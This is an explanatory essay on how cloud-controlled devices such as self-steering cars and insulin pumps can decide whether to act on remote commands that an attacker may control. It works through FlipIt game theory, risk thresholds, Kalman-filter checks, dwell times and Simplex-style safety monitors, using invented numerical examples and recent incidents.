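# When a cloud-controlled device should act on the signals it receives

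## The decision a cloud-controlled device faces

A cloud-controlled device is a machine that takes some of its commands or measurements from software on remote computers. Cars, drones, insulin pumps and industrial refrigerators can all work this way. The remote software can do calculations that the machine's own computer cannot, but an intruder who secretly takes over the remote computers can send the machine orders that look exactly like genuine ones. The machine therefore needs a rule for deciding whether to act on each signal or fall back on its own equipment. *Flip the Cloud* (Pawlick, Farhang and Zhu, 2015) looks for that rule using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

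### A car with optional cloud steering

A car that keeps itself in its lane uses a feedback loop. A camera films the road markings, an onboard computer works out how far the car has drifted from the middle of the lane, and a motor turns the wheels slightly to correct the drift. This cycle repeats many times a second. Each measurement reflects the effect of the last correction, so the loop removes small errors before they grow.

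The car is now connected to a *cloud service*, a program the carmaker runs in a data centre that receives reports from the car and can send back steering commands. The car is the *device*. It can act on a command or ignore it and leave the steering to its own lane-keeping, which is then the *local controller*. A defender and an attacker compete for control of the cloud service. The *defender* is the administrator who runs it for the carmaker and can win it back after a break-in, for example by replacing its keys and reinstalling its software. The *attacker* spends money and effort to take it over without anyone noticing.

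Pawlick and colleagues assume that in such a takeover the attacker gains complete control and the defender cannot detect it, so the defender has to carry out clean-ups without knowing whether they are needed. Security specialists call this kind of well-funded, patient and hidden attacker an advanced persistent threat. The *probability of compromise*, *p*, is the share of time for which the attacker controls the service. It is also the chance that the attacker is in control at a random moment, which makes it the natural starting belief for a car that has just received a command.

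The service might send measurements, such as the position of a lorry that the camera cannot yet see, instead of commands. The car's own controller would then do the steering, but it would rely on data that an attacker could falsify, so the car would face the same choice between using the signal and doing without it.

### What the cloud offers and what each mistake costs

A car on its own can react only to what its sensors detect, but a service that receives data from thousands of cars can know about ice beyond the next bend or a lane that closed an hour ago. Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, in *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*, reviewed research on cloud control from 2012 to 2026 and list large-scale optimisation, shared maps, fleet-wide learning and anomaly detection among the benefits. They also sort control work by speed. Stabilising a machine takes decisions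 every few milliseconds, while safety supervision works in seconds, optimisation in minutes, and learning over much longer periods. They advise keeping the fast, safety-critical loops on the machine or on computers close to it, because a remote link adds delay and sometimes fails. For the car, this means that the cloud should not make the tiny corrections that keep it in its lane, but can usefully send slower commands, such as an instruction to move half a metre to the left before a stretch of roadworks.

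If the car obeys an attacker, it may steer into a barrier or oncoming traffic, whereas if it ignores an honest service, it usually just drives a little worse using only its own camera. Refusing every command would make the connection useless, and it would not always be safer, even though obeying an attacker is usually the worse error. When snow covers the lane markings, the camera loses the lane, and the command that the car ignores may be the only good information available. An insulin pump poses the same problem, but the harms occur over different timescales. One malicious overdose can kill within hours, while years without good remote advice leave the patient with poorer control of blood sugar and the slow damage that follows.

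Delays, outages and faulty updates are reason enough to build a fallback, even if nobody attacks the device. An attacker, unlike a network fault, can time a wrong command to do the most harm.

### Why a valid signature does not settle the matter

The obvious defence is a digital signature, a number that the service computes from a message using a secret key. The car uses a matching public key to check that the number fits the message. Someone who only listens in on the radio link therefore cannot alter a signed command or forge a new one.

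The signature check shows that the message came from the service, or at least from someone with the service's key, but not who controls the service. An attacker inside the service can make it sign any command, and the command will pass the car's check. Pawlick and colleagues consider attackers who obtain cryptographic keys, or exploit software flaws unknown to the maker, and then stay hidden. Attestation, by which a computer proves what software it is running, and verified computation, which attaches a proof to a result, can partly address this problem.

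Carmakers' systems have had security flaws of this kind. Shah (2026), in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*, described finding, with a fellow security researcher, a way to unlock one manufacturer's cars through the company's own online systems. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers* covers flaws, since patched, that let hackers unlock doors and start engines. According to McRae (2026), in *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*, more than a third of the software vulnerabilities in connected cars come from external apps, websites and cloud services. Unlocking a car is very different from steering it at speed, and none of this is evidence that anyone has hijacked a moving car through its maker's cloud. But it does give designers a reason not to assume that a command is legitimate just because it arrives through the proper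 channel.

### Supermarket refrigerators, October 2026

Attackers have already abused remote control of physical equipment on a large scale. They remotely triggered the defrost function of refrigerators belonging to some of France's largest grocery chains, and fresh food spoiled (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*). Temperatures rose as high as 50 degrees and some units caught fire (The Irish Times, 2026, *Hackers heat up hundreds of French supermarket fridges*). A second wave within a month hit shops in at least seven more European countries, from Ireland to Estonia (gHale, 2026, *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning*). Early in November, five United States agencies jointly warned businesses that rely on commercial refrigeration (CBS News, 2026, *Federal agencies warn organizations about potential cyberattacks on industrial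 refrigerators*).

The cause was probably a weakness in the controllers rather than a hijacked cloud service, since the Danish firm behind the software blamed outdated firmware on the affected units. The case is still instructive because refrigerators need to defrost regularly, and one whose controller refused every defrost command would ice up. The harm came from a legitimate command given at the wrong time and in the wrong amount, which a controller can't detect from the form of the command alone.

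Measurements can be falsified too. Martin describes earlier work by the security firm Claroty, which showed that a compromised refrigeration controller could switch off the cooling while still reporting normal temperatures to staff. Claroty counted more than 2,700 of these controllers reachable from the internet. Nobody has established whether the October attackers used the same flaws.

In an older case that ended better, an intruder allegedly got into the control system of the Bowman Dam, north of New York City, and gained control of a gate that regulates the water level. Workers happened to have disconnected the gate for repairs, so the intruder could not use it to change the water level.

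### The vocabulary of game theory

The defender's and the attacker's choices depend on each other, so a designer who wants to know how often the attacker will control the service has to consider both together. A small game with invented numbers introduces the terms. On a given night, the defender either audits the cloud service or leaves it alone, and the attacker either breaks in or waits. The defender loses 1 whenever it audits. If the attacker breaks in on a night without an audit, the defender loses 4 and the attacker gains 1. If the attacker tries to break in on a night with an audit, the attempt fails and the attacker loses 3 in tools and access.

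| Defender's payoff, attacker's payoff | Attacker breaks in | Attacker waits |
|---|---|---|
| Defender audits | −1, −3 | −1, 0 |
| Defender does not audit | −4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A *player* is anyone whose choice affects the result, here the defender and the attacker. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good a result is for one player. For example, an unnoticed break-in is worth 1 to the attacker. A *strategy* is a plan, such as "audit every night". A *best response* is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other player's strategy. If the defender never audits, the attacker's best response is to break in every night.

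A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing alone. Two drivers who both keep to the right are in equilibrium, since neither would do better by switching sides. The audit game has no such equilibrium in fixed plans. If the defender always audits, the attacker waits. If the attacker always waits, the defender stops paying for audits. The attacker then breaks in, and the defender goes back to auditing.

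The players can resolve this with *mixed strategies*, choosing at random with set probabilities, such as a 1/4 chance of auditing each night. If the defender audits with probability *a*, the attacker's average payoff is (1 − *a*) − 3*a* = 1 − 4*a* for breaking in and 0 for waiting. These are equal when *a* = 1/4. If the attacker breaks in with probability *b*, the defender loses 4*b* on average by skipping the audit and 1 by auditing. These are equal when *b* = 1/4. When both probabilities are 1/4, neither player can do better by changing strategy, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

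In equilibrium, each player's rate depends on the *other* player's payoffs. If an audit reduced the defender's payoff by 0.4 instead of 1, the rate of break-ins would fall to one night in ten, but the defender would audit exactly as often as before. Unlike this game, FlipIt, which researchers use to model the contest over a cloud service, runs without end and hides each player's moves from the other.

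*Bayes' rule* is the correct way to revise a belief on new evidence, by weighing how often each possible cause would produce that evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker controls an insulin pump's dosing service on 10 days out of 100 and requests an unusually large dose on 9 of them, while the honest service requests one on 9 of its 90 days. Half of the large requests then come from the attacker, so a large request raises the probability that the attacker is in control from 10% to 50%. In a signalling game, where a receiver gets a message from a sender of unknown type, the receiver revises its belief about the sender in this way before it acts.

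### Strategic trust

*iSTRICT* (Pawlick, Chen and Zhu, 2018) distinguishes three grounds on which one party might trust another: reputation, which is the record of past behaviour; promises, such as contracts and policies; and the context of the interaction. The paper builds on the third and calls the result *strategic trust*, a judgement about what the other side will do, based on what it stands to gain. Unlike reputation, strategic trust can be assessed before there is any evidence of bad behaviour. For the car, the designer estimates what a takeover would cost the attacker, what the attacker would gain from each command the car might obey, and what the defender is willing to spend on winning the service back. From these estimates, the designer predicts how often the attacker will be present and which commands the attacker will send.

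Their case against reputation is that connected devices may deal with each other only once, which leaves no record to consult, and that attackers can corrupt reputation systems with fake feedback. The first reason hardly applies to a car that exchanges messages with the same manufacturer for years. A better reason follows from their own description of the attacker. A good record reflects the conduct of whoever controlled the service at the time. An attacker may have taken control last night after ten years of sound commands, and a patient attacker will keep sending sound commands until a harmful one is more useful.

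Contracts fail for a different reason. They bind the carmaker but not the attacker. A contract can provide compensation to the victim of a crash, but it doesn't help the car decide whether to turn the wheel. Contracts matter indirectly, because a carmaker liable for crashes has more reason to pay for frequent clean-ups, which make its service more trustworthy.

The weak point of strategic trust is that it depends on numbers nobody can observe directly. An extortionist, a thief and a hostile government would value a crashed car very differently, and a designer who guesses wrong about the attacker's gains will misjudge the risk in every command.

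Bowers and colleagues and van Dijk and colleagues introduced FlipIt, a model of stealthy takeover, in 2012 and 2013. In 2015 *Flip the Cloud* combined it with a signalling game, using the example of one cloud service, one device and an unmanned vehicle. In the combined model, the contest for the service determines how suspicious the device should be, and the device's readiness to obey determines how much the service is worth to an attacker. In 2017 Pawlick and Zhu proposed strategic trust for devices under persistent attack and applied it to medical equipment in *Strategic Trust in Cloud-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with an Application to Glucose Control*. The *iSTRICT* paper of 2018 extended the model to several cloud services at once and used control theory to work out the physical effects of good or bad data on the machine. Pawlick and colleagues tested it in simulation on two autonomous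 vehicles that relied on remote measurements, and it did better than naive policies.

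## Giving the device a controller of its own and sorting signals by risk

The car's onboard lane-keeping steers whenever the car rejects a command from the cloud. It also computes a steering angle continuously, so the car can check the cloud's command against that angle.

### The car's own steering

In *Flip the Cloud*, Pawlick and colleagues use the bicycle model of a car, which treats the two front wheels as a single wheel and the two rear wheels as another. The car drives at constant speed along a straight lane, and only the steering changes. Its *deviation*, *z*, is the sideways distance in metres from the middle of the lane. Its *heading*, *θ*, is the angle between the car and the lane, in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). The *steering angle*, *δ*, is the angle between the front wheel and the length of the car. Close to the middle of the lane, the car moves according to two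 equations:

d*z*/d*t* = *v*₀*θ* + (*a v*₀/*b*)*δ*

d*θ*/d*t* = (*v*₀/*b*)*δ*

Here *v*₀ is the speed, *a* is the distance from the rear wheel to the centre of gravity, and *b* is the distance from the rear wheel to the front wheel. The car drifts sideways when it points away from the direction of the lane, and turning the front wheel adds a little more drift by swinging the centre of gravity outwards. The car turns faster at higher speed. The equations are approximate, apply only to small angles, and do not cover a skid.

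The local controller works by *state feedback*, which means that it computes the steering angle from the car's current state:

*δ*_car = −(*k*₁*z* + *k*₂*θ*)

The minus sign makes the car steer back towards the middle. The gain *k*₁ sets how hard it steers for each metre of deviation. The gain *k*₂ sets how strongly it straightens up as it returns, which damps the motion and stops the car from swinging past the middle. When the car acts on a cloud command, *δ*_cloud replaces *δ*_car, so the car's own correction disappears from the equations.

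The example uses illustrative values: a speed of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), *a* = 1.35 m, *b* = 2.7 m, *k*₁ = 0.05 radians per metre and *k*₂ = 0.6. With these values, a car one metre off centre and pointing straight ahead turns its front wheels by 0.05 radians, or about three degrees.

### Sorting commands by their distance from the car's own

Pawlick and colleagues label a cloud command *high-risk* if it differs from the car's own by more than a threshold *τ* (|*δ*_cloud − *δ*_car| > *τ*), and *low-risk* otherwise. The label doesn't depend on who sent the command. Whether the car should act on a low-risk command depends on how likely it is that the attacker controls the cloud.

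The rule restricts an attacker more than a fixed cap on steering commands would. Suppose that *τ* is 0.02 radians, a little over one degree. Under a cap of 0.02 radians, an attacker can hold the wheels at that angle, and with no correction to oppose the turn, the car is 0.85 m off centre in about 1.4 seconds. That puts a car 1.8 m wide at the marking of a lane 3.5 m wide. Under the rule, the car's own steering angle changes as the car drifts, and the attacker's commands have to stay within 0.02 radians of it.

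The rule still lets an attacker push the car off centre. Suppose the attacker always sends the car's own command plus a constant bias *d*, where *d* is no larger than *τ*. The steering angle is then −(*k*₁*z* + *k*₂*θ*) + *d*. The car holds a steady line when neither its heading nor its deviation is changing. A steady heading requires a steering angle of zero, and a steady deviation requires a heading of zero. This leaves −*k*₁*z* + *d* = 0, so *z* = *d*/*k*₁. The attacker can therefore shift the car's steady position by at most *τ*/*k*₁, which is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 m. With the numbers above, the car covers most of that distance in two seconds. It then drives parallel to the lane, 0.4 m off centre, with the attacker commanding a steering angle of zero.

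A bias that changes over time can push the car further than a constant one. If the car is weakly damped, the attacker can reverse the bias in time with the car's own side-to-side swing. With *k*₂ = 0.6 this gains almost nothing, because the car hardly swings. With *k*₂ = 0.2 and the same threshold, the attacker can push the car up to 0.74 m off centre, nearly twice as far as with a constant bias. The local controller's damping therefore affects security as well as comfort, and a designer who relies on *τ*/*k*₁ should check how the car responds to biases that vary.

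A tight threshold limits the honest service as much as it limits the attacker, and the cloud's command is useful only when it differs from the car's own. For example, suppose the cloud tells the car to move half a metre to the left before roadworks. Holding the car there takes a command that differs from the car's own by 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 radians, so with *τ* = 0.02 the car would label the instruction high-risk.

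| Threshold *τ* (radians) | Steady shift open to either side | Furthest push by a varying bias, weakly damped car (*k*₂ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 m | 0.37 m |
| 0.02 | 0.40 m | 0.74 m |
| 0.025 | 0.50 m | 0.92 m |
| 0.04 | 0.80 m | 1.48 m |

At 0.025 the honest service can achieve its half-metre shift, but an attacker can also push a weakly damped car over the lane marking. Raising *k*₁ does not remove this trade-off, because doubling *k*₁ halves the shift available to both the attacker and the honest service. It also makes the car react twice as strongly to camera errors.

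An alternative is to limit the effect of the commands instead of the commands themselves. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) does this for a human pilot with an automatic assistant, using a filter that keeps the vehicle within a narrow tube around the course the pilot alone would have flown. The tests froze the assistant's command, reversed its sign and amplified it 35 times. The filter cut down the frozen and amplified commands and moderated the reversed one. For the car, such a filter would limit how far the cloud can move it directly, instead of through steering angles, but the car would have to simulate continuously where it would have been without the cloud.

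### Sorting measurements by how much they surprise

When the cloud sends measurements instead of commands, the car has no command to compare. In *iSTRICT*, Pawlick and colleagues instead compare each measurement with a prediction from a *Kalman filter*, a standard method for estimating the state of a machine from noisy data. At each step, the filter uses its last state estimate, the last control action and a model of the machine to predict the next state and the sensor reading that should result. The actual measurement minus this expected reading is the *innovation*. The filter corrects its estimate by a fraction of the innovation, called the gain, which is small when the sensor is noisy and larger when the model is less reliable than the sensor.

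Each cloud service has its own threshold *ε*. A measurement is low-risk if the size of its innovation is at most *ε*, and high-risk otherwise. If the device decides not to trust a measurement, it sets the measurement's innovation to zero, and the estimate follows the model's prediction for that step.

Suppose the cloud reports the car's sideways position ten times a second, the threshold is 0.15 m and the gain is 0.3 (again illustrative numbers). The filter predicts 0.10 m and the report gives 0.16 m. The innovation is 0.06 m, which is below the threshold, so the estimate moves to 0.118 m. If the report gives 0.60 m instead, the innovation is 0.50 m and the measurement is high-risk. If the car rejects it, the estimate stays at 0.10 m.

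This rule has a weakness that the rule for commands does not. The car computes its own steering command from its own camera, which an attacker in the cloud cannot touch, but the filter's prediction depends partly on earlier reports from the cloud, so an attacker can move it away from the true value in small steps. Each false report that exceeds the prediction by 0.15 m moves the estimate by 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 m, and the next prediction starts from there. If the car has no other measurement of its position, ten reports a second shift the estimate by 0.45 m every second. The controller keeps steering the *estimated* deviation to zero, so after two seconds the real car is about 0.9 m off centre, although every report has been low-risk. If the filter also uses the camera, with the same gain, the camera's measurements pull the estimate back and the error stops growing at 0.15 m. A device should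 therefore keep at least one independent sensor in the filter, even if that sensor is poor.

*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviews two decades of research on what an attacker can do while staying below a threshold. It reaches the same general result for unstable processes, that the estimation error can grow without limit while no alarm sounds. The paper's own example is a chain of seven connected water tanks in which the operator measures only the level of the first. A suitable pattern of false pump commands keeps that level within its threshold while the level in the sixth tank moves far from where it should be. Like much of this research, the example assumes an attacker who knows the model and the threshold. That is pessimistic for a one-off chemical plant but fair for a mass-produced car, which anybody can buy and take apart.

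Anand and colleagues also describe a useful way to choose the threshold. The *reachable set* is all the states an attacker can bring about without crossing the threshold. The designer computes this set, or a slightly larger one that is easier to compute, and checks that it contains no dangerous states. For the car, the furthest an attacker can push it, 0.40 m or 0.74 m, has to be less than the 0.85 m to the lane marking.

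Tight thresholds also reject genuine measurements. If the noise follows a bell curve, a threshold of two standard deviations rejects about one genuine report in 22, and a threshold of three rejects about one in 370. At ten reports a second, that means a false rejection about every two seconds or every 37 seconds. Losing a single report matters little, since the prediction fills the gap. False rejections do more harm when the model is wrong, for example on ice, where the car does not turn as its equations predict. The innovations are then large because the prediction is bad, so the car rejects one good report after another when it needs them most.

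### Handing control back and forth

A car that sometimes follows the cloud's commands and sometimes steers itself keeps switching between two controllers. This switching can make the car unstable even if each controller is stable on its own, meaning that it always brings the car back to the middle.

Suppose that the local controller steers back hard, that the cloud steers back gently for a smoother ride, with a quarter of the gain on deviation, and that both are weakly damped. When the car is to the left of the middle, the local controller pulls it back sharply, so it crosses the middle with high sideways speed. The cloud takes over at that moment, and its gentle correction lets the car go about twice as far to the right as it had been to the left. The local controller then takes over again and pulls the car back even faster. The swings would die away under either controller alone, but with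 this switching they grow unless damping removes more than half of the motion in each half swing.

This exact pattern would rarely arise by chance, but an attacker can produce it. Under the sorting rule, whoever controls the cloud can influence when the car switches by choosing whether each command falls inside or outside the threshold. An attacker who can only delay an honest service's messages has some of the same influence. Testing with regular switching patterns is not a sufficient safeguard. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) constructs a system that stays stable under every repeating pattern but becomes unstable under a pattern that never quite repeats.

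The usual remedy is a *dwell time*, a minimum time between switches. Suppose each controller has its own energy-like measure of how far the car is from rest, which it reduces at a rate *λ*. At a switch, the new controller's measure can be higher than the old one's, say by a factor of at most *μ*. After a time *T*, the net factor is *μ*e^(−*λT*), which is below 1 whenever *T* is greater than ln *μ*/*λ*. With *μ* = 4 and *λ* = 1 per second, a dwell time of about 1.4 seconds is enough.

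For linear controllers like these, the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives a theorem by Geromel and Colaneri that if every controller is stable, some dwell time always keeps the switched system stable, and a computer can find one by solving matrix inequalities. For controllers of a machine whose dynamics are not fully known in advance, *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) derives an explicit bound of the same form, the logarithm of the growth at a switch divided by the logarithm of the decay per step.

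The main drawback, as Hespanha et al. (2003) point out, is that a badly performing controller may have to stay in charge until the waiting time ends. That is intolerable if the controller is a hijacked cloud. The car should be able to drop the cloud at once and wait only before switching back to it. All the decay then has to happen under local control, so with the numbers above the car would steer itself for about 2.8 seconds before accepting the cloud again.

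Switching also has a drawback, since the local controller usually performs less well. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) treats switching to a safe fallback as worthwhile when the expected saving in future control costs exceeds the cost of switching plus the value of the lost service. That saving grows with the machine's distance from its target state, so only a large disturbance justifies a switch.

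All of this assumes that the cloud is a stable controller. A dwell time protects the car when the service is honest but the link is unreliable. An attacker's commands, however, may be unstable, and the car needs either the threshold or a direct check of what each command would lead to in order to guard against them.

### Simplex and safety filters

The *Simplex architecture* makes such a check. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a simple safe controller, an unverified high-performance controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on critical machines and to update control software while it was running. In the car, the cloud is the high-performance controller and the local controller is the safe one. For each command, the monitor checks only whether the local controller could still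 recover if the car carried it out.

The running example shows how this differs from the threshold rule. Suppose the middle of the car must stay within 0.85 m of the middle of the lane, and the car receives a command every tenth of a second. The cloud repeatedly orders a steering angle of 0.04 radians, twice the threshold. The threshold rule labels even the first command high-risk. A Simplex monitor accepts eight in a row, because after the eighth the local controller could still hold the car to about 0.73 m. It refuses the ninth, because the car would then reach 0.88 m. The monitor therefore allows both an honest service and an attacker much more freedom, until a command would put recovery at risk.

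How much freedom the monitor can allow depends on how well the designer knows the set of recoverable states. If the monitor overestimates the set, the car can crash, and if it underestimates the set, the car refuses harmless commands. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a less cautious monitor for a small delivery robot that has to stay within one metre of its path. Recoverable sets are computed in advance for many ranges of path curvature, and the robot combines those that fit the stretch of path ahead. The robot also has several safe controllers, and a command passes if any one of them could recover. Control returns to the fast controller once the robot is well inside a region from which its safe controller is certain to converge. This condition replaces a fixed dwell time,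 and a margin at the edge of the region prevents rapid switching. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, both in simulation and on the physical robot. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, under a tenth of the control period. The robot's top speed is 1.5 metres per second, though, and a car on a motorway is a much harder case.

A *safety filter* corrects a command instead of switching controllers. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) gives the standard form, which uses a *control barrier function*, a number *h* that is positive while the machine is safe and falls to zero at the boundary of the safe region. The filter picks the command closest to the requested one that keeps the next value of *h* at or above (1 − *γ*) times its current value, where *γ* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *γ* = 0.2, a car with 0.5 m of margin must keep at least 0.4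 m at the next step. The filter leaves commands unchanged far from the boundary and allows only a slow approach near it. A predictive filter instead checks that a workable backup path to a safe state will still exist after the command, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains.

Filters interfere less than Simplex but have other defects. Jäger and colleagues note that small fluctuations near the boundary can switch the constraint on and off very quickly, which wears out the steering motor, and that for some machines the filter has to solve a hard optimisation problem within every control period. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) examines how adding a filter to a stable controller can create new resting points, where the machine is safe but stuck away from its goal. Blending the two controllers' commands in varying proportions avoids sudden jumps, but two reasonable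 commands can cancel each other out. For example, if the cloud steers left around an obstacle and the local controller steers right, averaging their commands can send the machine straight towards it.

Recent work increasingly builds on Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses it as the basis for protecting machines whose learned controllers are too complex to verify completely. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the idea from control to perception, where a simple, checkable component and a learned one can help each other. Certifying the local fallback remains difficult, however, and Ali and colleagues list it among the open problems of cloud control.

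### When a filter makes trust unnecessary

This kind of safety check does not depend on who sent the command, so it is very useful against a hidden attacker. *A Data-Driven Safety Preserving Control Architecture for Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) places the check on the machine. An emergency controller takes over if a received command exceeds the limits of the motors, or if the worst possible next state would leave the region where normal control works. The proof covers cases where the attack detector misses the attack, or where the attacker changes the detector's alarm to an all-clear on its way to the machine.

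*A Data-Driven Approach To Preserve Safety and Reference Tracking* (2024) adds two guarantees that a designer should look for in any fallback. The emergency controller can start from every state the networked controller can reach, and normal control can safely resume after a finite number of steps. The paper also addresses a common side effect of emergency controllers, which may take the machine far from where it was supposed to be, by preparing several safe resting points instead of one.

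So the car does not need to judge whether to trust the signals it receives when it can locate itself with its own sensors, its local controller can recover from every state that the monitor allows, and nothing that can happen inside the safe set does much harm.

A safety filter is vulnerable when its measurements come from the cloud, because false data can make it check commands against the wrong position. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) requires the safety condition to hold for every state that is still plausible given the suspect readings. This preserves the safety guarantee, but the more states are plausible, the fewer commands pass. The car on a snow-covered road is close to the limit of this approach, because many positions are plausible and only the cloud's report may narrow them down. The same is true when there is a lorry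 around the bend, because only the cloud has the information about where the safe set ends. In both cases the car has to decide whether to believe the cloud before it can run the check.

A device can cause harm without leaving its safe set, and this harm is easy to overlook. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) injected faults into a simulated car's high-level commands. The faulty commands made the car skip required checkpoints, enter restricted areas or use up its fuel allowance without driving dangerously. A Simplex monitor detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its trips both with the monitor and with no protection. A monitor that also predicted whether the trip could still succeed raised this to 73%.

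These commands came from faults, but an attacker could send the same ones. The better monitor worked because the car had its checkpoints and fuel allowance and could predict when a command would make it miss a checkpoint or exceed the allowance. The filter can cover any harm that the device can define and predict this way. A cloud that sends the car on a slightly longer route every day, or an insulin service that keeps blood sugar at the high end of the permitted range, does damage that can't be detected from any single command. To limit that damage, the device needs to estimate how likely it is that an attacker is in control.

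## Estimating how often an attacker holds the cloud

The defender cannot see takeovers, but it knows how often it resets the cloud service and can work out how often an attacker would find it worthwhile to retake it. Those two frequencies determine the probability of compromise. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) introduced the game usually used to model this contest.

### The rules of FlipIt

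Two players compete for one resource, here the cloud service. Play never ends, and either player can move at any moment. A move costs a fixed amount and gives the player complete control of the service. If the player already had control, the money is wasted. Neither player sees the other's moves. A player finds out who has held the resource only by moving (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025, *BG-FlipIn*).

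Each player earns a steady reward while in control and tries to maximize its long-run reward minus the cost of its moves. *Flip the Cloud* considers only periodic strategies, in which a player moves at equal intervals. The defender resets the service *f*_D times a month, and the attacker takes it over *f*_A times a month.

Each player also picks the time of its first move at random within its first interval, which gives the schedule a *random phase*. Without it, two regular schedules could keep a fixed gap between the players' moves, and that gap would determine how long each player holds the service. If both players move once a month, an attacker who always moves a day after the defender holds the service for nearly the whole month, while one who always moves a day before the defender holds it for one day each month. Averaged over all possible starting times, each player in this example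 holds the service half the time.

### Each player's share of the time

Suppose the defender moves at least as often as the attacker. In the interval between two resets, the attacker moves at most once, and does so with probability *f*_A/*f*_D. The takeover is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval, so on average the attacker holds the service for half of it. The attacker's share of the time is therefore

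*p* = *f*_A/(2*f*_D) if *f*_D ≥ *f*_A

If the attacker moves more often, the same argument with the roles exchanged gives the defender a share of *f*_D/(2*f*_A), which leaves the attacker with

*p* = 1 − *f*_D/(2*f*_A) if *f*_A > *f*_D

If the attacker never moves, *p* is zero, because the defender starts in control.

If the service is reset once a month and an attacker takes it over once every two months, half of the months contain a takeover. Each takeover lasts half a month on average, so the attacker holds the service a quarter of the time. Doubling the number of resets would halve this share if the attacker kept attacking at the same rate, but a sensible attacker would reconsider that rate.

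### Payoffs and equilibrium

Let a month in control be worth *v*_D to the defender and *v*_A to the attacker, and let each move cost them *c*_D and *c*_A. Their average monthly payoffs are

defender: *v*_D(1 − *p*) − *c*_D*f*_D

attacker: *v*_A*p* − *c*_A*f*_A

In a Nash equilibrium, the two frequencies are best responses to each other. (Pawlick and colleagues misprint the formula for the attacker's best response in *Flip the Cloud*, where the attacker maximises the defender's payoff, and have it right in *iSTRICT*.)

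Suppose again that the defender moves more often. Substituting *p* = *f*_A/(2*f*_D) turns the attacker's payoff into *f*_A × (*v*_A/(2*f*_D) − *c*_A). If the bracket is positive, each extra takeover raises the payoff, so the attacker speeds up until it moves more often than the defender. If the bracket is negative, each takeover lowers the payoff, so the attacker stays away. The attacker settles for a moderate rate only if the bracket is zero, which means that *f*_D = *v*_A/(2*c*_A). The defender adds resets until another one would no longer raise its own payoff, which happens when *f*_A = 2*c*_D*f*_D²/*v*_D. Inserting the value of *f*_D gives the attacker's frequency.

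| Case | Resets, *f*_D | Takeovers, *f*_A | Attacker's share, *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c*_D/*v*_D < *c*_A/*v*_A | *v*_A/(2*c*_A) | *c*_D*v*_A²/(2*c*_A²*v*_D) | ½ (*c*_D/*c*_A)(*v*_A/*v*_D) |
| *c*_D/*v*_D = *c*_A/*v*_A | *v*_A/(2*c*_A) | *v*_D/(2*c*_D) | ½ |
| *c*_D/*v*_D > *c*_A/*v*_A | *c*_A*v*_D²/(2*c*_D²*v*_A) | *v*_D/(2*c*_D) | 1 − ½ (*c*_A/*c*_D)(*v*_D/*v*_A) |
| The service is worthless to the attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
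| The service is worthless to the defender only | 0 | a single takeover | 1 |

The first row is the most favorable to the device. It applies when the defender's cost, relative to what the service is worth to it, is lower than the attacker's. The probability of compromise is then half the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's, multiplied by the ratio of the attacker's value to the defender's. This probability is always below one half, and the designer needs only the two ratios to calculate it.

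As in the audit game, the defender's rate depends only on the attacker's value and cost. The attacker only breaks even, because its average stay of 1/(2*f*_D) = *c*_A/*v*_A months is just long enough to recover the cost of getting in. In the third row, the defender breaks even instead.

### Numbers for the car

As an invented example, suppose a month in control of the steering service is worth 4 to the defender and 2 to the attacker, and each move costs either of them 1. The defender then resets once a month, the attacker takes over once every two months, and *p* = ½ × 1 × 2/4 = 0.25.

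If a takeover costs the attacker 5 instead of 1, the reset rate falls to 0.2 a month, the takeover rate falls to 0.02, and *p* falls to 0.05. Although the defender resets once every five months, the service is safer because the attacker takes over only about once every four years. Cutting the defender's cost to 0.2 while the attacker's stays at 1 also gives *p* = 0.05. Either change raises the defender's monthly payoff from 2 to 3.6.

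The two routes leave the cars with different risks, though. When takeovers are expensive, they are rare but last two and a half months on average. When resets are cheap, takeovers happen every ten months and last two weeks. A longer stay gives an attacker more time to study how the cars respond, and *p* does not reflect that.

### What the costs stand for

In *iSTRICT*, Pawlick and colleagues describe defender moves that may include changing cryptographic keys or passwords or installing new hardware. In *Efficient State Estimation of a Networked FlipIt Model*, Collins, Gherna and colleagues (2025) have the defender reinstall the operating system or restore a virtual machine from a clean image, and they count downtime as part of the cost. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied FlipIt to password resets, key rotation, refreshing virtual machines and auditing clouds.

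An attacker's move may use a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker), a stolen key, tampered hardware or a trick on an employee. The Naikon group, which targeted governments around the South China Sea from 2010 to 2015, used a file that looked like a Word document but installed spyware. Such a file costs far less than a new exploit.

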